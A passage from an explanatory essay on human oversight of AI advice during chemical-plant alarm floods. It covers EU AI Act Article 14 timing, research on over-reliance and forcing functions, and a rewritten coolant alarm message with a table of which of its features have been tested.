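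The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not name refineries or chemical plants. It is debatable whether an assistant that only writes advice counts as a safety component. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but the duties for listed high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a plant has to check which date applies before treating Article 14 as a current duty.

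Vicente and Matute object that the law relies on human oversight without defining adequate oversight. The experiments support this objection. Awareness of over-reliance is the easiest part of Article 14 to provide, but a reminder to be careful did not improve accuracy in the vehicle task.

### A rewritten alarm message

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe forcing functions as a way of changing what it costs people to engage with advice. Waiting and answering first make quick acceptance more expensive. During a flood, it is better to make checking cheaper, and the coolant message could do so like this:

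> The reactor is heating because coolant flow is low. The probable cause is a blocked strainer.\
> Cut reactor feed to 70% now.\
> Read PDI-206, the pressure drop across the strainer.\
> If it is above 0.5 bar, switch to the standby strainer.\
> If it is below 0.5 bar, do not switch. Suspect the coolant valve.\
> Without action, automatic shutdown is expected at about 14:45.

The message has 49 words and takes about 12 seconds to read, compared with 19 seconds for the original recommendation and explanation. Checking PDI-206 on the same screen might add five seconds. The feed cut comes first because it reduces the heat whichever fault is responsible. The strainer switch depends on the PDI-206 reading because direct instructions influence people. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which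 people agreed with an AI more when it told them what to do than when it conveyed information neutrally.

| Feature of the message | Tested? |
| --- | --- |
| Probable fault and action | Yes, with students in a simulated chemical plant. AI guidance sped up their response to simple faults but not to an alarm flood |
| Deciding reading | Only in other tasks. People checked AI answers faster with source passages, and a highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes |
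| Result that would prove the diagnosis wrong | Partly. Security analysts and students decided better with counterfactual explanations than with plain text, but took 4.5 seconds longer |
| Action that suits both faults, placed first | No |
| Clock time instead of a countdown | No |
| The whole message, with operators in a flood | No |

The message leaves out the current value of PDI-206 so that the operator has to get an up-to-date reading from the instrument. Software that can read PDI-206 should still check it before identifying the strainer as the cause, and should withdraw the diagnosis if the pressure drop is normal. The operator's check then protects against remaining software errors, such as using an old value or misreporting a new one. It can't protect against a faulty PDI-206, so the plant would need a second instrument or somebody at the strainer with a gauge.
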